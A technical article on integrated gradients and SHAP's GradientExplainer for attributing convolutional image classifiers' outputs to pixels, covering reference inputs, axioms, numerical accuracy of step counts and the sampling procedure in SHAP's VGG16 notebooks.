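# Integrated gradients and SHAP's GradientExplainer for convolutional networks: reference inputs, stability and computing cost

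## Attributing an image classifier's output to its pixels

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the model's output among its input features. Each feature receives a signed number, its *attribution*, which is the amount of the output that the method assigns to it. A negative attribution means that, according to the method, the feature lowered the output. For an image classifier the features are pixels, and drawing all their attributions as an image gives an *attribution map*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. GradientExplainer, a class in the SHAP software library, implements a closely related method. Both methods add up gradients of the network's output at points between a reference input and the image.

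An attribution map can reveal when a classifier is right for a bad reason. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, cite a network that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph. A map with its largest values on the snow would reveal this. But the map describes only how the model reached its score, and snow can contribute most of a "wolf" score without having anything to do with what makes an animal a wolf. Ayyar and colleagues therefore warn that these methods relate outputs to inputs and make no causal inferences.

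The image classifiers in the early work on both methods were convolutional networks. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford computer-vision lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), this architecture dominated vision tasks from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since taken over. Integrated gradients needs only the gradient of the output, which can also be computed for a transformer, so the method works on both architectures, although numbers measured on one may not hold for the other.

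### From pixels to class scores

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a block of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of the red, green and blue channels. A *convolutional network* turns that block into one score per class, layer by layer. Its main operation, described in Li and colleagues' Stanford CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses small grids of weights called filters. A 5×5×3 filter holds 75 weights. At each position on the image, the network multiplies the 75 numbers under the filter by the weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Sliding the filter over every position where it fits gives a 28×28 grid of responses, and six filters give six such grids. Training sets the weights, and according to the notes, filters in the first layer often come to respond to oriented edges or opposing colours, and those in deeper layers to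 larger structures such as eyes or letters.

A simple nonlinear function follows each convolution. It is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function. Pooling layers then shrink the grids by replacing each small region with its largest value (max pooling) or its average (mean pooling). Finally, fully connected layers combine the remaining numbers into one score for each class. *FALCON* (2018), a paper on secure predictions with convolutional networks, uses the standard name for these scores, *logits*.

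An attribution map can divide either a class's logit or its probability among the pixels, and the choice matters because these are different quantities. A logit is the network's score for a class and can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits s₁, s₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1, by the rule pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 3, 1 and 0, the cat probability is about 0.84. If the dog logit drops to −1 and the others stay the same, the cat probability rises to about 0.94, although the cat logit is still 3. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with logits for this reason when they used gradients to generate a typical image of a class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, also take the logit as the output to explain, whereas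 Sundararajan and colleagues define the model as a function with values between 0 and 1, which suits a probability.

### What a gradient measures

The derivative of the cat logit with respect to one pixel value is the rate at which the logit changes when that value alone changes slightly. If the derivative is 0.02, raising the value by a small amount δ raises the logit by about 0.02δ. The *gradient* is the list of all these derivatives, 3,072 of them for the small image above.

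Backpropagation computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every pixel in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues give the rule for each kind of layer. A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged if its input was positive and otherwise sets it to zero. A max-pooling layer sends the derivative to the position that held the maximum and zero to the other positions in the region. A convolution applies its own filter, flipped, to the derivatives. For each pixel, their map shows the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels, so bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would move the score the most.

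The derivative of the classifier's score with respect to a pixel measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in that pixel, but not how much of the current score is due to the pixel's current value.

### Where coefficient times value stops working

For a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value is a fair way to divide credit for the output among the features. For example, f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 has an output of 6 at x = (4, 1), and this method credits 8 to the first feature and −3 to the second. Lowering x₁ from 4 to 0 reduces the output by exactly 8 whatever the value of x₂, so the credit doesn't depend on the other feature or on which feature is removed first. The two credits also add up to 5, the difference between the output at (4, 1) and the output of 1 at (0, 0).

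Sundararajan and colleagues observe that practitioners regularly debug linear models by inspecting the products of coefficients and feature values, and that the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network. Multiplying gradient by input is therefore a reasonable first attempt at attribution, but the results can fail to sum to the output even in very small examples. Sarpong and Commey use the model f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) as a running example. The derivative with respect to each feature equals the value of the other feature, so both derivatives are 1. Gradient times input therefore attributes 1 to each feature, for a total of 2, while the model's output is only 1.

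The derivative at (1, 1) holds only at that point. It is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0 at (0, 0). The effect of x₁ also now depends on x₂, so no contribution belongs to x₁ alone. A convolutional network with ReLUs and max pooling has both problems on a large scale. Its logit is exactly linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off and no pooling maximum changes position, but many of these changes happen between a black image and a photograph, and each one changes the coefficients.

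*Saturation*, the flattening of a model's output once an image contains enough evidence for a class, is an especially awkward case. A little more or less evidence then makes no difference to the score, so the gradient is near zero even for features the model depends on. Deleting features one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that when either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant even though the output collapses when both are removed.

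### Why an attribution needs a reference

The failures above are a reason to look beyond the input's immediate surroundings, which requires deciding how far to go and in which direction. Sundararajan and colleagues start from how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Crediting a pixel therefore means comparing its presence with its absence, but a network has no built-in way to represent an absent pixel. A network with 3,072 inputs needs 3,072 numbers, and setting one to zero does not remove it. In ordinary pixel values, zero in all three channels is black.

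The usual solution is to choose a *reference*, an input that represents absence, and explain the difference between the classifier's outputs for the image and for the reference. A reference is also called a "baseline" in papers and a "background sample" in SHAP.

Even the linear example had a reference input, because gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros, as Shrikumar and colleagues note. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, instead credits each feature of a linear model with its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If the averages of x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 1, the credits at (4, 1) change from 8 and −3 to 2 and 0, although the model and the input are the same. The second feature's credit is now zero because its value equals its average.

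Sundararajan and colleagues look for a reference input whose prediction is neutral and propose the black image for object recognition. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. Probably the most useful advice comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used all zeros, because the images' background is zero. For DNA sequences they obtained sensible results by shuffling each sequence several times and averaging over the shuffled versions, which together form a *reference set*.

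### Sharing credit among players

A reference defines what it means for a feature to be absent, but we still need a rule for sharing credit among features that work together, as in the product x₁x₂. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is such a rule from game theory. A player's Shapley value is their marginal contribution to a game, averaged over all orders in which the players can join.

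Suppose Anna working alone earns 10, Ben working alone earns 20, and the two together earn 50. If Anna starts, she brings in 10 and Ben's arrival adds 40. If Ben starts, he brings in 20 and Anna's arrival adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives Anna (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and Ben (40 + 20)/2 = 30. The shares add up to 50, and the surplus of 20 that neither could earn alone has been split evenly. For d players, with v(S) the earnings of a group S, the share of player i is

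φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that leave out player i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's shares in two games add up when the games do.

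SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats features as players in a game. The payoff of a group of features is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Since most models cannot take an input with missing values, Lundberg and Lee average the output over possible values of the unknown features. If the features are independent, this means keeping the image's own values for the pixels in the group, replacing the other pixels with those of a reference image, running the network, and averaging the outputs over references. For images, independence is assumed mainly for convenience, since neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

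In the example f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so each feature's share is 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so the shares are 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey obtain the same shares with integrated gradients and regard both answers as valid, each relative to its own reference.

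The exact calculation is infeasible for images because the number of groups is 2ᵈ for d features, which is already more than a million for 20 features. Sampling a few joining orders reduces the work, but Sundararajan and colleagues count 10,000 runs of the network for a single order on a 100×100-pixel image. They also suspect that the intermediate images, which combine parts of the photograph and the reference, could be so unlike the training data that they distort the result.

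The *Aumann-Shapley value*, from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, extends the Shapley value to players who can participate by degrees. All players increase their participation together from none to full, and each is credited with its marginal contribution at every point along the way. Integrated gradients is this value with pixels as the players, whose participation increases as the reference gradually changes into the image.

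Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the model min(x₁, x₂), with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ remains the smaller feature as both grow in proportion from the reference to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective, which seems right. Although GradientExplainer is part of the SHAP library, it uses the first method, averaging integrated gradients over a set of references.

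### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | the model, narrowed to one output: the logit or probability of one class |
| x, xᵢ | the input to explain, and its i-th feature |
| x′ | the reference |
| α | position on the straight path x′ + α(x − x′), from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input |
| m | step count: the number of points on one path at which a program evaluates the gradient |
| n | sample count: the number of random pairs of reference and path position that GradientExplainer draws for one input |
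| B | the number of references in the reference set |

In Lundberg and Lee's paper, x′ instead means a list of ones and zeros that marks which features are present.

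## Integrated gradients on GoogLeNet with a black reference image

GoogLeNet is a 22-layer convolutional network that sorts colour photographs of 224×224 pixels into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the preprint that preceded their 2017 paper, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so most of the pixels with large gradients weren't necessary for the prediction.

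Dimming photographs tested whether GoogLeNet's output saturates. Multiplying every pixel value by a number α between 0 and 1 gives a series of images from black to the original. For thirty random ImageNet images, the probability of the top class rose and then flattened as α increased, in most cases by about α = 0.2. The logits also flattened, so softmax was not the only cause. For the photograph of a camera, the gradients were large while the image was still very dark and nearly zero at full brightness. Integrated gradients therefore adds up the gradients over the whole series.

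### The formula and the proof of completeness

Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the model's output along the straight path, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). When α increases by a small amount δ, feature i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)δ. The chain rule adds up the effects of all these changes:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives the total change in g:

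f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Integrated gradients credits each feature with its own term of this sum:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The attribution is the feature's change from the reference multiplied by the average derivative along the path. The derivation also proves *completeness*, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). With a black reference, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the pixel value, so the method is gradient times input with the gradient averaged over all brightness levels.

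The proof must account for the fact that a ReLU has no derivative at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that f is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions with limited steepness, which include common deep networks, as long as f has a derivative at almost every point of the path. max(x₁, x₂) fails this last condition on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because it has no derivative anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂.

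### A one-feature example

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Moving from the reference 0 to the input 2 changes the output by 1, but the derivative at the input is 0, so gradient times input gives the only feature an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the path x = 2α, where it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average of 1/2 by the input change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, as completeness requires.

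For a real network, a program usually approximates the integral by a sum over m points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

With m = 4, the program evaluates the derivative at x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Only the first point contributes, since backpropagation uses a derivative of 0 for a ReLU whose input is exactly 0. The attribution is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The *completeness gap*, the difference between the required sum and the sum obtained, is also 0.5.

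| Step count m | Points with derivative 1 | Attribution | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Going from 5 steps to 10 doesn't reduce the error here, because the error depends on where the points fall relative to the bend at x = 1.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would show whether a poor attribution came from a flaw in the method, a flaw in the model or an unnatural test image. So they argued from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution method should have.

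| Axiom | Requirement | Why integrated gradients meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. | Every other feature has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so this one receives the whole change. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero. | Its derivative is zero everywhere. |
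| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. | The formula uses only the gradients of the function, whatever the layers inside. |
| Linearity | The attributions for a·f₁ + b·f₂ are a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂. | Derivatives and integrals have the same property. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). | The derivation above proves it. |
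| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions. | The two features stay equal all along the straight line, so their derivatives do too. |

The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a), as the one-feature example shows. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje) and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance. Both pass the score back through the network layer by layer, and they replace derivatives with differences between two finite values, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which have the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both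 networks, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation each give different attributions for the two networks.

### Why the path is straight

A *path method* adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input, and different paths divide the same total differently among the features. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). If we draw the path in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and that of x₂ is the area above it. The curve x₁ = t², x₂ = t gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, even though the two features are interchangeable in f. The straight line gives 1/2 to each.

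A path that crosses the diagonal could still produce equal areas by chance, so the general proof uses a function that changes only on one stretch where the path is off the diagonal. Suppose x₁ and x₂ start equal and end equal, and neither moves backwards, but x₂ is ahead of x₁ on some stretch. Let both equal a at the start of that stretch and b at its end. Define c(z) as 0 for z below a, z − a between a and b, and b − a above b, and take f = c(x₁)c(x₂). This function is symmetric in the two features, but the path lies above the diagonal wherever f changes, so the first feature gets more than half of the credit. Any path on which the two features separate therefore violates symmetry for at least one function.

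This is weaker than the uniqueness that the 2017 paper claimed. Symmetry constrains features only when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, and Lerma and Lucas construct a method that follows a straight line in those cases and a curve in others. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, rule out such methods by adding *affine scale invariance*. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when, for example, a feature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match. Since a change of units can turn any reference into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones, the path must have the same shape everywhere. Symmetry forces the path between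 all zeros and all ones to be straight. The result doesn't rule out *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which chooses a curved path to suit the particular model and image.

### The gap in the uniqueness proof

The 2017 paper also claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. It relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a shared project, rather than a new proof. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a classifier's score can fall as a pixel gets brighter, and attributions can be negative.

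Their counterexample is again f = x₁x₂, now with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). Take the path that goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and then to (1, 0). The first leg contributes nothing because x₁ is 0. On the second leg f rises by 1 as x₁ changes, and on the third it falls by 1 as x₂ changes, so the attributions are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. This method satisfies all four axioms. But the path raises x₂ to 1 and brings it back to 0, although x₂ is 0 in both the reference and the input. Friedman's theorem covers only *monotone* paths, on which each feature moves in one direction. For a function that never decreases, neither a monotone path nor an average over such paths can produce a negative attribution.

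The repair is an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their reference values towards their input values. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages over monotone paths. They extend the result to networks with ReLUs and max pooling, provided the paths do not run along the kinks.

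The axioms in the repaired theorem do not favour integrated gradients over the Shapley value, which is also an average over monotone paths, each of which changes one feature at a time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show how far the two methods can differ, using the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 2). The Shapley value splits the output evenly between x₁ and x₂, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁ because x₁ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors. They find the integrated gradients split more sensible for this function, but think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best. The corrections to the proofs do not change any attribution map, and none of the axioms determines which reference to use.

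### The case for a black image

Sundararajan and colleagues use a black reference image with GoogLeNet partly because the network assigns it a probability near zero for the class in question. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is then almost the same as f(x), so the attributions sum to approximately the prediction itself. This argument holds only when the output being explained is a probability. A logit of zero has no special meaning, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

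The reference should also contain no signal, so that whatever appears in the map comes from the input. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but if it were used as the reference, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, but the researchers suggest that black may give cleaner maps of edges. A drawback they do not discuss is that, with a black reference, a black pixel in the photograph always gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

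### What the maps showed

For GoogLeNet, Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) show a selection of photographs, each with one map from integrated gradients and one from gradient times input. They judge that integrated gradients better reflects the distinctive features of the image, but report no measurement to support this.

The 2016 preprint compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient in two tests. In the first, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels, about 10% of the image, in batches of 100. Over 150 random images, the score fell further when they ranked the pixels by integrated gradients. The second test used 100 images with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. In 82 of them, integrated gradients placed a larger share of its attribution inside the box than the plain gradient did. The average difference was 8.4 percentage points.

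Neither result establishes accuracy, for reasons given in the preprint. Blacking out pixels creates images unlike anything in the training data, which could lower the score regardless of how much the network relied on those pixels. The box test assumes that the network should use only the object, but in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly the leaf may be real evidence for the class. The researchers admit that they ultimately relied on inspecting many maps, which they describe as subjective and prone to cherry-picking. The 2017 paper repeats the objections to both tests but leaves out the numbers.

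The paper's medical example is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. With a black reference, the attributions for one photograph concentrate on a few small spots that appear to be lesions. They are negative inside the spots and positive at the edges, which Sundararajan and colleagues take to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. That may be right, but a network that looks for dark spots would also produce negative attributions there, because with a black reference a negative attribution means that brightening the pixel lowered the score on average along the path. The researchers marked the visible lesions on the photograph and confirmed that the attributions point to them, but one photograph is not enough to establish how often the map would miss a lesion or highlight healthy tissue.

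### How many steps, and what the completeness gap misses

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though some networks need more. They advise developers to check whether the attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′) and to increase the number of steps, m, if they don't. The check takes little computation because it needs only the two outputs and a sum.

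*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap equals the integral's numerical error summed over all features. If every feature's error is small enough, the gap must be small too. The appendix of *Explaining Explanations* (2020) relies on this when it multiplies a bound on one feature's error by the number of features to bound the total error. But a small gap doesn't guarantee that each feature's error is small, because an attribution that is too high can cancel one that is too low.

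This happens if we add a second feature to the earlier example. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1), with the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 2). The first feature raises the output by 1 in the first half of the path and the second raises it by 1 in the second half, so the exact attributions are 1 and 1. Five steps give 0.8 and 1.2. A single step gives 0 and 2, which is as wrong as the plain gradient. In both cases the attributions sum to exactly 2, so the completeness gap is zero. The output rises at a constant rate along the path, so the total can be correct even when the split between the features is wrong.

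*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured how much approximate integrated gradients differ from the exact values in convolutional networks. Its algorithm finds every point on the path where a ReLU switches or a pooling maximum changes position. The gradient is constant between these points, so one evaluation per segment gives the exact integral. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, using a black reference and every test image. They chose step counts by the recommended completeness check and compared the attributions with the exact ones. The mean relative error was about 25% for the small network, 24% for the medium one and 45% for the large one.

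Other experiments have been more reassuring. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared attributions on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, with those from 300 steps and found 128 steps sufficient. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) checked the total and the individual contributions separately, though for routes through a network rather than for pixels. With a black reference and 1,012 validation images from one class, the total was within 1% of the output difference at 8 steps. At 64 steps, the errors of individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. Both papers used a larger step count as the standard of accuracy. This is weaker than an exact calculation, but anyone can do the same check by computing the map again with more steps and seeing whether the individual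 attributions change.

The way a program adds up the gradients also matters. The trapezoidal rule includes both ends of the path and gives each of them half weight. In the two-feature example, it finds the exact attributions with five intervals. To come within 5% of the exact attributions on the CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed the following average numbers of gradient evaluations, leaving out images that required more than 1,000:

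| Network | Exact calculation | Sum from the left end of each interval | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

They recommend the trapezoidal rule for this reason, although for some images it was less accurate than the simpler sums.

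## SHAP's GradientExplainer on VGG16

Integrated gradients with a single reference gives zero attribution to every pixel that matches the reference, such as a black pixel when the reference is black. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* by averaging integrated gradients over many references, a method they call *expected gradients*. GradientExplainer estimates that average by random sampling. The SHAP library includes a demonstration on VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

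*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) illustrates the problem by comparing two related methods on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference gave low attributions to the dark parts of the images. DeepSHAP, which extends DeepLIFT to a set of references, used 1,000 random ones and highlighted some dark regions that plausibly matter. The evidence is a handful of images, with no measurement of the effect.

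### From two integrals to one expectation

Let p(x′) be the probability density of the references. Expected gradients weights the integrated gradients for each reference by that density:

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα ] p(x′) dx′.

For a reference set of B images, the outer integral is just the average over the B images. The inner integral is also an average, because a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a density of 1 on that interval. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ does not depend on α, so it can move inside, and the two averages merge into one:

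EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) ],

where x′ is a random reference and α is an independent, uniformly random position on the path. A program can estimate this expectation from n random pairs (x′, α) by averaging the expression in brackets. Computing integrated gradients separately for 50 references with 50 steps each would take 2,500 gradient evaluations. GradientExplainer uses 200 by default, however large the reference set is, and accepts some random error in exchange.

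Integrated gradients attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) for each reference x′, so expected gradients attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the references. Erion and colleagues write that the attributions sum to the output for the sample, which is true only if that average is zero. SHAP's documentation of GradientExplainer states the sum correctly.

Erion and colleagues used attributions during training, for example to penalise a network for giving neighbouring pixels very different attributions. This meant computing new attributions at every training step, so they needed a method that took little compute. One random pair per image was enough because the errors averaged out over many steps. Explaining a single prediction takes more pairs, since there are no later steps to average out the error. For their own attribution maps, they used 100 samples.

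They also compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data with correlated features. The benchmarks hide or restore features in order of their attributions and measure how the model's output or accuracy changes. Expected gradients did better on 17 of the 18, mostly by less than 3%. The reported p-value of 0.00007 overstates the evidence because it is calculated as if the scores were independent, when many are variants of the same test.

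### The sampling loop

e0hyl, in *背景知识* ("Background knowledge"), a blog post, quotes the loop from SHAP's TensorFlow code. For each sample, the program:

1. draws a reference x′ at random from the reference set;
2. draws α uniformly between 0 and 1;
3. blends the two inputs into αx + (1 − α)x′;
4. computes the gradient of the chosen output at the blend;
5. multiplies the gradient, feature by feature, by x − x′.

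The attribution map is the average of these products. Here is a run with four samples for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) and (1, 0) as the reference set. The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 2x₁x₂ and x₁².

| x′ | α | Blend | Gradient | Product for x₁ | Product for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.18, 0.09) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0.6) | (1.2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
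| (0, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) | (1.28, 0.64) | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | (0.2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 0.37 | 0.68 |

The exact expected gradients are 1/3 and 2/3. The estimates add up to about 1.05, while completeness requires a sum of 1, since f is 1 at the input and 0 at both references. Individual samples can be much further off (the first row adds up to 0.27 and the third to 1.92) because each measures how fast the output is changing at only one point on the path.

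### The VGG16 notebook

SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* uses 50 ImageNet photographs as the reference set. It explains two of them, numbers 39 and 41, for the two classes with the highest outputs. With 200 samples for each image and class, the four maps require 800 gradients.

The notebook attributes the output to the activations entering an inner layer, `features[7]`, rather than to pixels, on the grounds that a layer closer to the output is easier to explain. PyTorch counts from zero and counts ReLU and pooling layers separately, so this "7th layer" is the network's fourth convolution. Its input is 128 grids of 112×112 activations.

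With fifty assorted photographs as references, the maps show why an image scores higher for a class than a typical ImageNet image does. Chen and colleagues used DeepSHAP in a medical example that shows how much the choice of references can matter. Age and sex dominated the explanation of a 67-year-old man's predicted mortality when the references were the general population, but both became unimportant when the references were other men over 60.

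If the explained image is one of the 50 reference images, expected gradients pairs it with itself in about one sample in 50, or about four times in 200 samples. These samples contribute nothing because x − x′ is zero. In the limit of many samples, the map is exactly 49/50 of the map from the other 49 references, so every attribution shrinks by 2% and the pattern stays the same. This applies when smoothing is off and the program multiplies by a difference, which the PyTorch code for inner layers does not always do.

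The class has the following options:

| Option | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `nsamples` | 200 | Sets the sample count n for each explained image and output. |
| `ranked_outputs` | none | Limits the explanation to the top few outputs. By default the program explains all of them, which for VGG16 means 1,000 maps per image. |
| `output_rank_order` | `"max"` | Ranks outputs by highest value, lowest value or largest absolute value, or accepts a custom list. |
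| `batch_size` | 50 | Sets how many blends the network processes at once, without changing the method. |
| `local_smoothing` | 0 | Sets the standard deviation of random noise added to the explained input. |
| `rseed` | none | Fixes the random draws so that a run is repeatable. |
| `return_variances` | false | Also returns a measure of the random variation. |

Because `ranked_outputs=2` selects classes separately for each image, the two photographs in the notebook can have maps for different classes. In a SHAP release built for Python 3.8, SHAP resets the random seed before each class, so every class gets the same references and positions, and differences between two maps of one image do not come from drawing different references. The reset does not cover smoothing noise in PyTorch, which comes from PyTorch's own random number generator, so a user of that release also has to set PyTorch's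 seed to make a smoothed map repeatable.

The documentation lists `return_variances` but omits how the option scales its output. In the same release, the code divides the variance of the sampled products, s², by √n. The variance of an average of n independent samples is s²/n, and its standard error is s/√n, so the returned number is neither. If s² is 2 and n is 200, the program returns about 0.14, while the variance of the attribution is 0.01 and its standard error is 0.1. Users can recover the standard error by dividing the returned number by √n and taking the square root.

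### What happens at an inner layer

SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* is a version of the notebook for Keras, another deep-learning library. It explains a different layer and a different output, although the two experiments look the same. Its calculation also differs from the one in the Python 3.8 release of the PyTorch code.

| | Keras version | PyTorch version |
|---|---|---|
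| Layer explained | input to the fifth convolution, 128 grids of 56×56 | input to the fourth convolution, 128 grids of 112×112 |
| Output explained | class probability | class logit |
| What the program blends | activations | images |
| What it multiplies the gradient by | difference in activations | activation at the blended image |
| Completeness in the limit | yes | no |

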